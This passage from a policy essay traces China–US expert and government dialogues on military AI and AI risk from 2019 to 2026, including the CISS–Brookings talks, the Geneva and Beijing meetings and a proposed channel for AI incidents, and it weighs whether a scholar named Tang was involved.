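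Li uses an American case to show how hard this may be. Li writes that in 2026 the Pentagon put Anthropic on a restricted list because the company would not allow its models to be used for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. Li presents this as a conflict between national security, a company's autonomy and the public interest. The article is weaker for not including a comparable Chinese case, because the question of whether a company can refuse its own military arises in both countries.

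CICIR also took part in a forum of nearly 30 experts on AI and international security, held on 14 January 2026 at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The militarization of AI was one of four main topics, and China's National Defense University also attended. CGAIG (2026) identified participants by institution, so Tang may have attended, but there is no evidence that she did.

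Tsinghua's CISS, not CICIR, has the longest-running exchange with Americans on the subject. It began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2019, and the two have held 14 rounds. Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng, both of CISS, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions moved haltingly up to 2024 as trust between the two countries declined. The scholars taking part generally agreed that governing AI-enabled weapons, especially autonomous ones, mattered most.

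The agenda has since widened to include the danger that terrorists or international criminal gangs might misuse advanced AI. In February 2026 CISS met Brookings in Munich, and separately met the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organization. The danger was an important topic at both meetings. Six Chinese scholars then published essays on it in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), including one on whether China and the United States can contain the risk. Segal and Tang's recommendations for cyberspace also included keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, but Tang is not one of the six essayists, and no published source shows that she took part in the dialogue.

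### The governments start talking again

Chinese and American officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they held no second meeting for the next two years. Sun Chenghao of CISS therefore overstates the meeting's effect when he writes, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), that it made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. Their one agreement on military AI in that time came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

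The official talks revived when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and counted them among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

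In early September, Xiao Qian argued in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that the upcoming talks could not end the rivalry but could help the two countries manage shared risks and avoid a crisis. Later that month, after another summit, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The 15 institutions had asked in 2024 for "emergency liaison" between major powers, which sounds much like this channel. The similarity is weak evidence that they influenced it, since a hotline is among the first measures governments consider when they fear an accident, and the two countries had already agreed on one for cyberspace in 2015.

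Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If so, the commitment is much broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained it. None of the accounts of these official steps mention Tang.
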